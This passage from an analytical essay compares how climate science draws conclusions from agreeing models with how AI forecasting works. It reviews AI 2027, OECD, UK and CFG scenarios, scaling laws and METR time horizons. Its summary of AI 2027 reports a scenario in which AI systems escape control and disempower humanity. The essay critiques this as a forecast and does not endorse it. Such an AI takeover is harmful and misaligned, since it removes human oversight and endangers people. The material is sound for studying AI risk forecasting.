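Real climate models are probably less alike than this. Parker cites studies of their errors in simulating past climate, which suggest that the effective number of independent models is perhaps a dozen. If 36 models count as 12 independent ones, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.06. But researchers can measure errors only for the climate they have observed, and errors in simulating a much warmer world could be more closely correlated.

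All the models may also misrepresent the same process. The philosopher Joel Katzav gives an example in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025). The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north, and it has collapsed in the past. In climate models from around 2010, it collapsed this century only if researchers added about ten times the best estimate of the fresh water that caused past collapses. If the models were too stable, they could all agree that the currents would survive and all be wrong. Giving related models less weight avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it cannot correct a flaw that every model has.

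A good match with the past also doesn't guarantee a good projection for conditions that nobody has observed. A model can reproduce recent warming because two of its errors cancel out, and they may not cancel in a warmer world. The models that AR6 judged to be warming too fast had done well overall on the usual tests against past climate. Many did badly only when researchers tested how their temperatures responded to rising greenhouse gases. Getting that response right doesn't necessarily make a model better at projecting regional rainfall, which the farming region needs to know.

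### What agreement can still establish

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker considered what scientists could learn when models agree on a question that is not yet largely settled. Agreement might show that a hypothesis is likely to be true, justify much more confidence in it, or make the claim to have evidence for it more secure.

When climate models all support the same hypothesis, it is likely to be true if at least one of them is likely to be right about it. To know that, scientists would need models that had a good record on similar questions or that covered enough of the scientists' uncertainty. Agreement should greatly increase confidence in the hypothesis only if the models would be much more likely to agree if it were true than if it were false. An omission common to all the models could make them agree in either case.

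A claim to have evidence is secure if it would still hold even if an assumption behind it turned out to be false. Twenty models could provide that security if they make different assumptions, but not if they all rely on the same doubtful one, because they would all be unreliable if it were false.

Parker called her findings "disappointing" because she could not show that ensembles met any of these conditions. She concludes that nobody knows how much evidence the models' agreement provides on such questions, not that the models are wrong.

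The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks she asked for too much. In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, he argues that agreement on a yes-or-no question is evidence unless the models are less accurate than a coin toss or much more likely to agree on a falsehood than on a truth. Testing would probably have exposed flaws that serious. In his example, each of ten models is 1.5 times as likely to support a hypothesis if it is true as if it is false. If the models were independent, their agreement would multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. Dethier then supposes that shared error explains the agreement five times as well as the truth does, and divides that figure by five. The odds still rise about twelvefold, which would take someone from 50 per cent confidence to more than 90 per cent.

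Dethier calls these assumptions pessimistic, but the result depends heavily on his dividing by five. Ten identical copies of one model would provide no more evidence than a single copy, a factor of 1.5, and he would have to divide by 38 to get that figure. Real ensembles lie somewhere between fully independent models and identical copies, and nobody has measured where. The example shows that weak, related models can together provide strong evidence, but not that climate models do.

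Dethier agrees with Parker about questions that require choosing between ranges of values. If every model puts climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, they also all put it between 1 and 5°C, so scientists cannot choose between the two ranges from agreement alone. They have to look at where the results fall within the range and how widely they spread. Much of the research that interests climate scientists involves choices like this, and agreement helps less with them than with the direction of a change.

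Parker's 2024 book suggests using the models' pattern of agreement to assess their reliability. Suppose researchers compare the direction of rainfall change that the models project at hundreds of places. If the models were little better or worse than coin tosses, they would often split almost evenly. If they nearly always agree, they must be either very reliable or very unreliable on this kind of question. Someone who initially thought "very reliable" was 48 times as likely as "very unreliable" could then be about 98 per cent sure that the models are very reliable.

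The method works only if the models are similarly reliable and the effective number is at least about six, so it would not work for the 20 models with a correlation of 0.5. Neighbouring places also tend to share errors, so hundreds of places count as fewer separate tests. Parker notes that strong agreement among models occurs mostly on questions scientists could already answer.

### Rainfall in central London

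Planners often want much more detail than the direction of a change. In 2009 the UK published the UKCP09 climate projections, which gave probabilities on a 25 km grid, fine enough to distinguish London from Oxford. For a medium emissions scenario, the central estimate was that summer rainfall in central London would fall by 20 to 30 per cent.

These figures came mainly from one Met Office model, whose grid boxes were nearly 300 km wide at the latitude of southern France. The researchers varied the model's uncertain settings, such as those that control how clouds form. For most runs they used a faster version with a simplified ocean, 50 metres deep and without currents. They then used statistical methods to turn the results into probabilities and add local detail.

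Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015) argue in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections* that this processing could not make up for errors in the model. The UKCP09 researchers estimated how far their model might be from the real climate by comparing it with other groups' models. But an error that all the models share does not show up in such a comparison. Frigg and his co-authors conclude that planners should not treat the projections as trustworthy probabilities for quantitative decisions.

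They do not deny that climate models are useful at larger scales, or that knowing roughly how the world will warm helps governments plan. Their objection matters most to somebody who needs exact numbers. A water company deciding whether to prepare for drier summers might reach the same decision with a much rougher projection. But if it sized a reservoir for the driest 10 per cent of published outcomes, it would be relying on the part of the distribution that is hardest to check.

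### When nobody knows enough for a probability

In 2021, Katzav and five colleagues, including Stainforth, argued more broadly that probability density functions "should not be used in the climate context", according to Dethier's *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models* (2023). These functions spread probability over a continuous range of outcomes. The group believed that they put most of the probability where the models cluster, even if the models cluster only because they are alike.

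A probability distribution can also make something unknown look merely improbable. Katzav compares the eruption of a supervolcano before 2100 with the rapid collapse of tall ice cliffs in Antarctica. Supervolcanoes have erupted before, but rarely, so a low probability is reasonable. Scientists don't yet know whether collapsing ice cliffs could raise the sea much by 2100, because the evidence is limited and conflicting. If a table gives 1 per cent for both, the reader cannot see that new research could easily change the figure for ice cliffs but would hardly affect the one for supervolcanoes.

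Treating every value as equally likely gives different answers depending on which quantity one chooses, so it is not a neutral way to represent ignorance. In a simplified formula, climate sensitivity is 1.2 ÷ (1 − f), where 1.2°C is roughly how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet without feedbacks, and f measures how strongly feedbacks such as water vapour amplify that warming. Suppose scientists knew only that sensitivity was between 2 and 6°C. If they treated every sensitivity in that range as equally likely, the chance of it being above 4°C would be 50 per cent. The same range corresponds to values of f between 0.4 and 0.8, with 4°C at 0.7. If they treated every value of f as equally likely, the chance would be only 25 per cent.

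Data can reduce this difference, but Katzav points out that the starting choice can still affect the result. This is a good argument against presenting one distribution as the only reasonable one. Researchers could still publish several, just as they could publish competing sets of weights for emissions scenarios.

### Possibilism

Possibilism is the view that model results show what could happen and that we should not assign probabilities to them. Parker describes an early version from Stainforth and colleagues, who in 2007 called the range of results a "non-discountable envelope". Planners cannot dismiss anything inside it, but more extreme outcomes may also be possible. If the 20 models show changes in summer rainfall between a 40 per cent fall and a 5 per cent rise, the range of possible changes is at least that wide.

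This makes a weaker claim than calling an outcome plausible. In the mathematical version of possibilism, each outcome has a possibility between 0 and 1, where 1 means fully possible. The probabilities of two outcomes that exclude each other add up, but for possibilities the rule is

possibility of (A or B) = the larger of the possibility of A and the possibility of B

Drying therefore counts as no more possible when eighteen models show it than when one does. This avoids treating shared errors as extra evidence, but also discards any real evidence in the agreement. If two models show wetter summers, wetter and drier summers may both be fully possible, and a farmer choosing crops learns nothing about which kind of summer to expect.

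Gregor Betz, another possibilist philosopher, saw a problem with even this modest claim. He defines an outcome as possible if it is consistent with everything we know. But all climate models contain assumptions that scientists know to be false, such as simplified rules for clouds, so a simulation as a whole is not consistent with what we know. A result that depends on a false assumption may be impossible in the real world.

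If Betz is right, the envelope may be too wide in some places as well as too narrow in others. It gives a reliable lower bound only if the results at its edges are real possibilities.

Katzav considers Betz's standard too strict, because no one can check a projection against everything scientists know. He would count an outcome as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that "at least approximately represents the basic way things are". For example, simple models in the 1970s and 1980s could not establish that greenhouse gas emissions might delay the next ice age. Katzav argues that scientists accepted this as a real possibility only once more detailed, three-dimensional models of the climate system showed the delay.

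That is more practical, but somebody has to decide whether a model approximates the climate well enough to show what is possible. This is hard because scientists usually cannot tell how much a model's flaws affect its predictions, which is also Katzav's main objection to probabilities.

Putting numbers on possibilities can also bring probabilities back in. For the RCP8.5 scenario, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report judged it at least "likely" that sea level would rise by 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. In 2017, Le Cozannet and colleagues treated that range as fully possible and gave greater rises a possibility of at most 0.34, meaning a probability of no more than 34 per cent. Katzav objects that this relies on the same doubtful probability range that possibilists wanted to avoid. A coastal planner also could not treat an outcome that might have a one-in-three chance as only partly possible.

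### Dethier's case and Katzav's reply

Dethier accepts that possibilism may suit some projections but rejects it as a general rule. He argues that all scientific models simplify, so a false assumption is not enough to discredit one. Astronomers, for example, can calculate how planets move while treating them as points. Critics should therefore explain why a particular flaw matters to a particular question. Hausfather and three colleagues found in 2020 that climate models dating back to the 1970s had predicted global temperature's response to greenhouse gases quite well. Describing such results only as possibilities would understate what scientists know.

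Dethier also argues that possibilism conflicts with successful research into the causes of past warming. Different causes leave different patterns, or "fingerprints". Greenhouse gases, for example, warm the surface but cool the upper atmosphere. Researchers compare the observed temperatures with these fingerprints. In Dethier's simplified version, they solve

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + v

where Y is the observed change, each X is the fingerprint of one cause, each β is that cause's share of the warming and v is natural variability. A β of 0.95 for greenhouse gases would mean that they caused 95 per cent of the warming.

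Scientists attribute warming to its causes by comparing observations with "fingerprints", the patterns of change expected from each cause. These fingerprints usually come from climate models. If the models showed only what was possible, this method could show only that humans might have caused the warming. Yet the IPCC considers human influence on the climate an established fact.

These studies use the ensemble as evidence, without having to treat its distribution as the final answer. A researcher who uses one model's fingerprint in effect assumes that the model is exactly right. Newer methods use the spread of fingerprints across the ensemble and have given more accurate results in tests. Dethier compares dropping the probabilities too early to rounding in the middle of a calculation. Even if scientists should give policymakers only a rough answer, they should keep the probabilities until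 the end of the analysis.

Finally, he argues that possibilists cannot correct for known biases. Suppose an extreme outcome has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any one model. The chance that it appears in none of 14 independent models is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49 per cent. Even an ideal ensemble therefore needs 14 models to have a better than even chance of including it, and an ensemble whose models cluster in the middle would need more. Somebody using probabilities can widen the distribution to allow for this, but a possibilist has only the models' results.

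Katzav replies that Dethier has misunderstood the case for possibilism. The problem is that scientists usually lack a reliable way to work out what a model's past successes and failures imply for its untested predictions, not that models simplify. The models themselves are scientists' main tool for working this out. For example, a model's record on global temperature is weak evidence of whether it can predict the collapse of the Atlantic currents. Katzav argues that being the best available method does not justify using an unreliable one, especially when governments depend on the results.

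Katzav thinks that widening the distribution often won't work for extremes. One common correction assumes that the real climate is like another draw from the pool of models, which is false if every model's Atlantic currents are too stable. Possibilists can also use evidence from outside the models, such as research on ice cliffs, to decide which extremes to take seriously. This answers Dethier's charge that they can say nothing about extremes, but it doesn't establish how much a planner should spend on preparing for them.

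Katzav's argument works well for the Atlantic currents and local rainfall, where scientists know the models have serious flaws but can't say how much those flaws matter. It is less convincing for the long-term rise in global temperature under high emissions. Katzav argues that models also represent natural variability poorly, which affects nearly every prediction, but the expected warming is much larger than that variability. Basic physics and evidence from past climates also support the expected warming.

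His reply is mainly about predictions, so it does little to answer the argument about past warming. A possibilist could point out that the fingerprint studies are only part of the evidence that humans caused that warming. But much of the other evidence also supports projections of future warming, which gives scientists a reason to assign probabilities to some of those projections too.

### Storylines about a single event

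Some climate scientists avoid much of this dispute by studying one event in detail. They use physical storylines, an approach associated with Theodore Shepherd, to describe a single physically consistent course of events and what would follow from it. Parker gives the example of "tales of future weather", which Hazeleger and colleagues proposed in 2015. Researchers take a damaging storm that people remember and simulate it again in a future climate, with a warmer sea, for instance. They might find that it would bring 40 per cent more rain, and then work out which streets would flood.

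A storyline in effect makes the storm part of the condition S. Researchers then don't have to estimate how often such storms will form or which way they will travel, both of which are hard to predict with climate models. They can concentrate on better-understood effects, such as the extra moisture that warmer air can hold.

A storyline is enough for some decisions. If the repeated storm would flood a hospital's basement, the hospital can move its generators upstairs at little cost without knowing how likely the storm is. But like RCP8.5 when used as a stress test, a storyline cannot show whether an expensive flood barrier is worth building. Researchers often choose extreme events for their serious consequences, so a reader could easily mistake a vivid storyline for a forecast.

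### What a planner can do with the results

The 18 models give the farming region a reason to prepare for drier summers, especially if scientists can explain the drying and the models simulate the region's past rainfall well. They do not justify putting the probability at 90 per cent. A farmer choosing between two crops that cost about the same needs to know only which kind of summer is more likely. Someone pricing drought insurance needs a specific probability, and would be wise to try several values.

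The IPCC's "likely" ranges offer planners a compromise between a full probability distribution and a bare list of possibilities. In its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC said that ice-sheet processes missing from its main estimate could raise sea level by several tenths of a metre more, but it could not give a precise probability for exceeding the likely range. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall can start from the likely range and build foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later.

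## What kind of claim do published AI scenarios make?

AI forecasters have no shared glossary like the IPCC's, so the word "scenario" on a cover tells a reader little. In appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, for example, the writers explain in the summary that they are not presenting full scenarios, but "structured projections" of what AI will be able to do over the next 36 months. Three tests are more use than the title:

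- Do the authors name their conditions? If they leave none open, they are making a prediction.
- Do they give any likelihood? It could be a percentage, a ranking or a phrase such as "our best guess".
- Would a miss count against the work? Authors who would have to admit a mistake if events went differently have made a prediction, whatever they call it.

A pure exploration would name its conditions, give no likelihoods and have nothing to miss. Few published AI scenarios are that tidy.

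### How its authors built *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a story, with dates, in which AI becomes better than people at every task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a top competitive forecaster. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

AI 2027 draws on trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends past trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores in straight lines. It projects faster progress from 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research substantially in the scenario, and warns readers that this part is much less predictable.

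AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains AI systems to do AI research. Early in 2026, its Agent-1 speeds up the company's work on algorithms by 50 per cent. Agent-2 can triple the pace of that work by January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it the following month. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

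A newspaper then reports that the system is out of control, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and by 2035 the closest things to humans are bioengineered creatures that the AI keeps to approve of its work. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses to make its systems safer, and humanity survives. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the outcomes as extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power".

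*AI 2027* presents its story as its authors' "best guess". The website says that the story is one of many possible futures and not a recommendation, and that the goal is "predictive accuracy". In a preface, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that "much of this is guesswork".

AI 2027 states almost no conditions for its forecasts. A projection might assume that computing power keeps growing at a given rate, but AI 2027 forecasts that growth as well. The exception is the split at the end, where each branch shows what would follow from one decision.

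AI 2027 also gives a likelihood for only part of its scenario. It describes the pace in 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that outperforms everyone at everything, as "roughly our median guess". It estimates that progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so this stage could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Separate forecasts by the same team cover when AI would reach certain milestones, but the story itself has no probability.

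A miss would clearly count against AI 2027. It includes details that anyone can check, such as a 30 per cent rise in the stock market in 2026 and a protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington. It also says that a similar story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 "aged remarkably well", and anyone who counts the hits from that story as evidence has to count the misses from AI 2027 too.

*AI 2027* is therefore a prediction, although its authors wrote it in the form of a scenario.

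### The likeliest year and the median year

Max Harms wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that nobody associated with the project seemed to expect events to move as fast as they do in the story. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, and Harms was not speaking for the whole organisation.) A story can be a "best guess", in the sense that it is more likely than any other single story, and still be faster than its authors expect.

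Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 5 per cent chance of being the year in which AI automates AI research, 2027 an 18 per cent chance, and the next three years 13, 9 and 7 per cent. The other 48 per cent is spread thinly over later years. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total passes 50 per cent. This forecaster would choose 2027 for a story while thinking there was a 77 per cent chance that automation would come later.

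Harms reported that on Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites, the most likely arrival date for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) was around the end of 2027, but the median was 2031.

The median is later because surprises can delay AI by more than they can bring it forward. If automated research is two years away, no breakthrough can make it arrive more than two years early, but a war over Taiwan could hold it up for much longer.

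Writing a scenario one step at a time also tends to leave out delays. According to Harms, the scenario was written by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. Suppose 20 unrelated events could each disrupt AI development, and each has a 5 per cent chance of happening. A writer who always picks the likeliest next step will leave out all 20, even though there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one happens. People who plan building projects make the same mistake, so the projects finish late.

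Harms predicted that readers would look back on *AI 2027* and call it too fast, and wished the authors had put their warnings about this somewhere more visible than places such as a footnote. Having the year in the title adds to the problem.

### Ten likely steps, one unlikely story

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". His main objection was that the story depends on a series of unlikely events. He supposed that it required eight such events, gave each a 5 per cent chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent for simplicity. The chance of all eight happening would then be about 4 in 100 billion.

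The argument also holds with higher probabilities. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent (0.8^10). A reader could correctly judge every step likely and still be wrong to expect the whole story to happen.

People tend to judge two things together as more likely than one of them alone, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983. They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

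Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than another group gave to a break for any reason. The invasion made the break easier to imagine, but a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. Marcus was reminded of the Linda problem when reading *AI 2027*, which is full of this kind of detail.

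### What the multiplication leaves out

The 11 per cent figure is right only if the steps are independent, and in *AI 2027* they are not. Most of them become much more likely if AI can greatly speed up AI research. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that it can, and that each of the ten steps has a 98 per cent chance of happening if it can and a 26 per cent chance if it can't. Each step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance of all ten happening rises from 11 to about 61 per cent.

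Marcus's figure is even more sensitive. If the first of his eight conditions keeps its 5 per cent chance, but each later one has a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones are met, the result is about 1 in 2,560, which is ten million times his answer. It is still small, so anyone who shares his doubts about the first condition should doubt the rest of the story.

Another reply is that nobody believes every detail. This is fair, since almost any detailed account of the future is very unlikely, including the one that turns out to be true. If 6,000 people joined the protest in Washington instead of 10,000, the authors' warning would still stand. But authors who can disown any detail afterwards can never be wrong, so they need to say beforehand which parts of the story matter.

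Different stories can also support the same warning. Harms went through *AI 2027* month by month and disagreed with much of it. Harms expected several companies to be nearly tied rather than one clearly ahead, doubted that China would steal Agent-2 by February 2027, and thought September 2027 was too early for Agent-4. In the story Harms considered most likely, people still lose control of AI, mostly in 2028.

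The probabilities of separate stories with the same ending can be added together. If 200 stories each have a 0.1 per cent chance and all end in loss of control, the chance of losing control is 20 per cent. But a sceptic could just as easily write 800 stories in which control isn't lost. Someone still has to estimate how likely loss of control is, because that can't be done by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story or by collecting more stories.

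Marcus had better objections than the multiplication. "AI 2027" did not analyse any alternative scenarios or say how likely each crucial step was. Its appendix gave forecasts of when AI would surpass the best human programmers, but by Marcus's reading only one of the three forecasters gave even odds of that happening by 2027. He also complained that Agent-3 depends on breakthroughs that the scenario names but does not explain. Harms, who was much more sympathetic, agreed that one of them, which lets AI reason without words, was a major uncertainty.

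### A forecast and then a plan

According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the US vice president, JD Vance. Marcus worried that this would backfire, because a story in which superhuman AI is close helps AI companies raise money, and one about a race with China encourages politicians to fund that race. If he is right, the forecast makes the events it warns about more likely.

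In July 2026 the team published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. This time the team openly made a recommendation. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes them as calling for "an international deal between all major world powers".

*Plan A* is a target-seeking scenario. It would be wrong if the deal it describes between the two governments could not work, but not if they never made the deal.

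Readers could easily mistake 2040 for the team's new forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander reminds them of Kokotajlo's "eerie accuracy" from 2021 to 2025. That accuracy is a good reason to listen to Kokotajlo on what will happen, but weaker evidence about which treaty would work.

### How the other teams chose their futures

Three other teams say they are not making predictions. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The UK Government Office for Science published five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published another five in *The future of AI*.

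The OECD scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. When an expert group discussed the plan in March 2025, several members objected that it left out politics, regulation and how widely people use AI. Others replied that scenarios have to be limited to be rigorous. One proposal was to start with capabilities, which seemed easier to assess than effects on society, and add the rest later (OECD, 2025).

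One advantage of this narrow approach is that its scenarios differ measurably. For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues estimated the longest software task that AI in mid-2030 could complete at least half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Their estimates were 4 hours if progress stalls, 2 days if it slows, 24 days if it continues and more than a month if it accelerates.

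The UK team wanted any government department to be able to use its set, so it included more scenarios. For its first set, in 2023, it chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13. For the 2026 set, the team added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote all the scenarios. It also stated that none of them includes any new action by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against them.

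CFG cites the SSPs, which describe how society might develop in climate scenarios, as one of its models. It reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. The final set has five scenarios, each with two endings.

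The futures CFG discarded include those in which anyone can download powerful AI models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG left these out because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because it thought such futures "unlikely". That is a reasonable choice for planning, but it means the share of bad endings in CFG's scenarios does not indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

The resemblance to climate scenarios is also limited because CFG did not run its stories through a separate model. It drew its graphs of computing power to match the stories, choosing faster growth for the scenarios with faster progress, so the graphs make the stories easier to compare but do not test them.

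### What do they mean by "plausible"?

None of the three teams says how probable a future must be to count as plausible. Hobbs and colleagues count a scenario as plausible if the evidence is "insufficient to discount" it, which is close to possibilism. The Government Office for Science relies on research and expert judgement and treats the ends of its scales as the extremes of what is plausible by 2030. CFG acknowledges that people can disagree about plausibility.

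All three also omit probabilities. The OECD's expert group had planned to assess the relative likelihood of each scenario, but the final paper says this would be difficult. The UK team put likelihoods outside the scope of its report, and CFG considered including them but decided against it.

Even so, some judgements about likelihood remain. Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts they consulted expected AI in 2030 to match the two middle scenarios, which roughly ranks the scenarios by likelihood. One of CFG's main takeaways is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely".

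The UK team lists among its key findings that "AI capabilities will continue to increase" and that a few large companies will probably still dominate the most advanced AI. It says readers should not interpret its findings as predictions. But neither of these findings is conditional, and the first would be wrong if AI stopped improving tomorrow.

### Which scenarios have expired?

The OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario was out of date almost as soon as it was published. It is based on information up to October 2025 and assumes that AI would level off at software tasks of about 4 hours. The UK report cites a figure of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper. That figure comes from METR, a group that tests AI systems. In March 2024 it had been about 4 minutes.

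AI had therefore already reached three times the level it was supposed to stay at until 2030. Progress could still stall in robotics, or later in every area. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. But the future they described, in which the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, is no longer possible.

CFG finished its scenarios in April 2025. In "Plateau", a shortage of data and investment has flattened progress by late 2026. Neither the investment shortage nor the plateau has occurred.

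The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents the 2023 set of scenarios, the slowest of which was "AI Disappoints". The UK team replaced it with "Slow Burn" in the 2026 set because the team now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. Even at the bottom of the new capability scale, AI in 2030 is substantially more capable than it was in mid-2026.

All five of the new UK scenarios could still happen, partly because AI progress in the slow ones doesn't slow down until after 2028. The two slowest, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, seem to fit the evidence least well. In both, AI is still "limited at producing novel insights" in 2030, yet by late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. These proofs don't rule out either scenario, because the UK team does expect AI to outperform experts in fields where answers are easy to check.

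In each case, the slowest scenario was the one that went out of date. This need not count as an error, because no scenario was offered as a prediction. But a reader who still uses the OECD paper could waste time planning for a stall that can no longer happen as described.

### What readers do with them

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care tested its plans against only three of the five UK scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows. The scenarios were deliberately published without weights, but the department in effect gave those two a weight of zero. It may have been right, and the three it chose are probably the hardest on its plans. But it did not test its plans against a future in which progress slows and the expected help from AI fails to arrive.

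The OECD scenarios also informed the International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review written for governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The OECD says that its paper contributed "empirical foresight" to the report's safety assessment. At least some press coverage also conveyed the uncertainty. The Northlines, a regional newspaper, reported the whole range from a plateau to superhuman AI, and the experts' low confidence in their own predictions.

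Officials who find similar futures in several of these reports should not treat them as independent confirmation. Bengio was one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper, and the safety report's writers also contributed to it. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, advised both CFG and the UK team. Kokotajlo and Lifland were in CFG's expert group, and CFG usually took its upper limits for computing power from *AI 2027*. Several reports with this much overlap may provide little more evidence than one, as with climate models that share code.

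The table shows how the four works do on the three tests.

| Work | Are the conditions named? | Is any likelihood given? | Would a miss count against it? | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Only where the two endings split | "Best guess", but no probability for the story | Yes | Prediction in the form of a scenario |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Yes, mainly the pace of progress and its causes | No, but experts expected the two middle scenarios | Hardly, since the range runs from a stall to superintelligence | Exploration |
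| Government Office for Science (UK) | Yes, including no new UK policy | Not for the scenarios | Only against the key findings | Exploration, with some predictions in the findings |
| CFG | Yes, with a list of assumptions for each scenario | No, but it calls non-disruptive futures unlikely | Only against that judgement | Exploration |

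## Can AI forecasting make projections as climate science does?

None of the four works in that table is a projection. A projection needs three things:

- an input that people control, so that the "if" refers to a real choice
- a model that turns the input into an outcome, which someone has tested on data its makers did not use to build it
- an uncertainty range for that model, because without one nobody can tell a failure from ordinary error

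Climate science meets all three requirements for projecting global temperature, but critics doubt the model and the range for summer rainfall in central London. A field, including AI forecasting, can therefore be ready to project some outcomes but not others.

### What could play the part of emissions?

Computing power is the best candidate for the role that carbon dioxide plays in climate projections. Training an AI system takes a countable number of arithmetic operations on chips that only a few companies can make, and governments already restrict who may buy them. A modeller could write low, middle and high scenarios for computing power. However, a company can use the same chips to train a model, run experiments or serve customers, so total computing power alone doesn't determine how fast AI improves.

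Investment is easy to find in company accounts, but the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps changing. Investors also put in more money when AI does well, so investment is partly a result of the progress it is supposed to explain.

Officials would most like to vary regulation, which is the hardest of the three to put into a formula. Climate modellers usually represent policy as a carbon price. An AI modeller could represent a rule as a cap on the size of training runs or as a delay of some months, but a duty to publish a safety plan has no obvious numerical equivalent.

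### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of data it learned from. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and arrived at

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of pieces of text in its training data. A model with 70 billion adjustable values, trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text, has a loss of about 1.94. Ten times as much computing power, split evenly between a larger model and more data, lowers the loss to about 1.86.

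This is a projection because developers choose N and D. Hoffmann's team tested its results by training a new model, which outperformed much larger ones. The uncertainty range was less reliable. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce one of the fits in 2024 and calculated that error bars as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

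The larger difficulty is that the formula predicts only a model's loss, while planners need to know what the model can do. The formula does not show whether a model with a loss of 1.86 can find a security flaw that a model with a loss of 1.94 would miss. It also covers only the initial training, whereas much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

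### Task length as a measure

METR, the group that tests AI systems, measures something closer to what planners want to know. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, mainly in software, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as

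P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 3-hour tasks.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of successive systems against their release dates and fits an exponential trend. For several years the horizon doubled about every seven months, but more recently it has doubled about every four.

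METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had few tasks that long. METR has since warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, so 12 hours is a safer starting point than a higher reading. The table extends the 12-hour figure two years forward.

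| Horizon at the start | After two years, doubling every 7 months (about ×11) | After two years, doubling every 4 months (×64) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 57 hours | 339 hours |
| 12 hours | 129 hours | 768 hours |
| 66 hours | 711 hours | 4,224 hours |

At 40 hours a week, the results range from about a week and a half of work to about two years. The doubling time matters less here than the starting figure, because moving from the bottom of the starting figure's interval to the top multiplies the result by 12, while changing the doubling time multiplies it by 6. The doubling time would matter more only after nearly three years.

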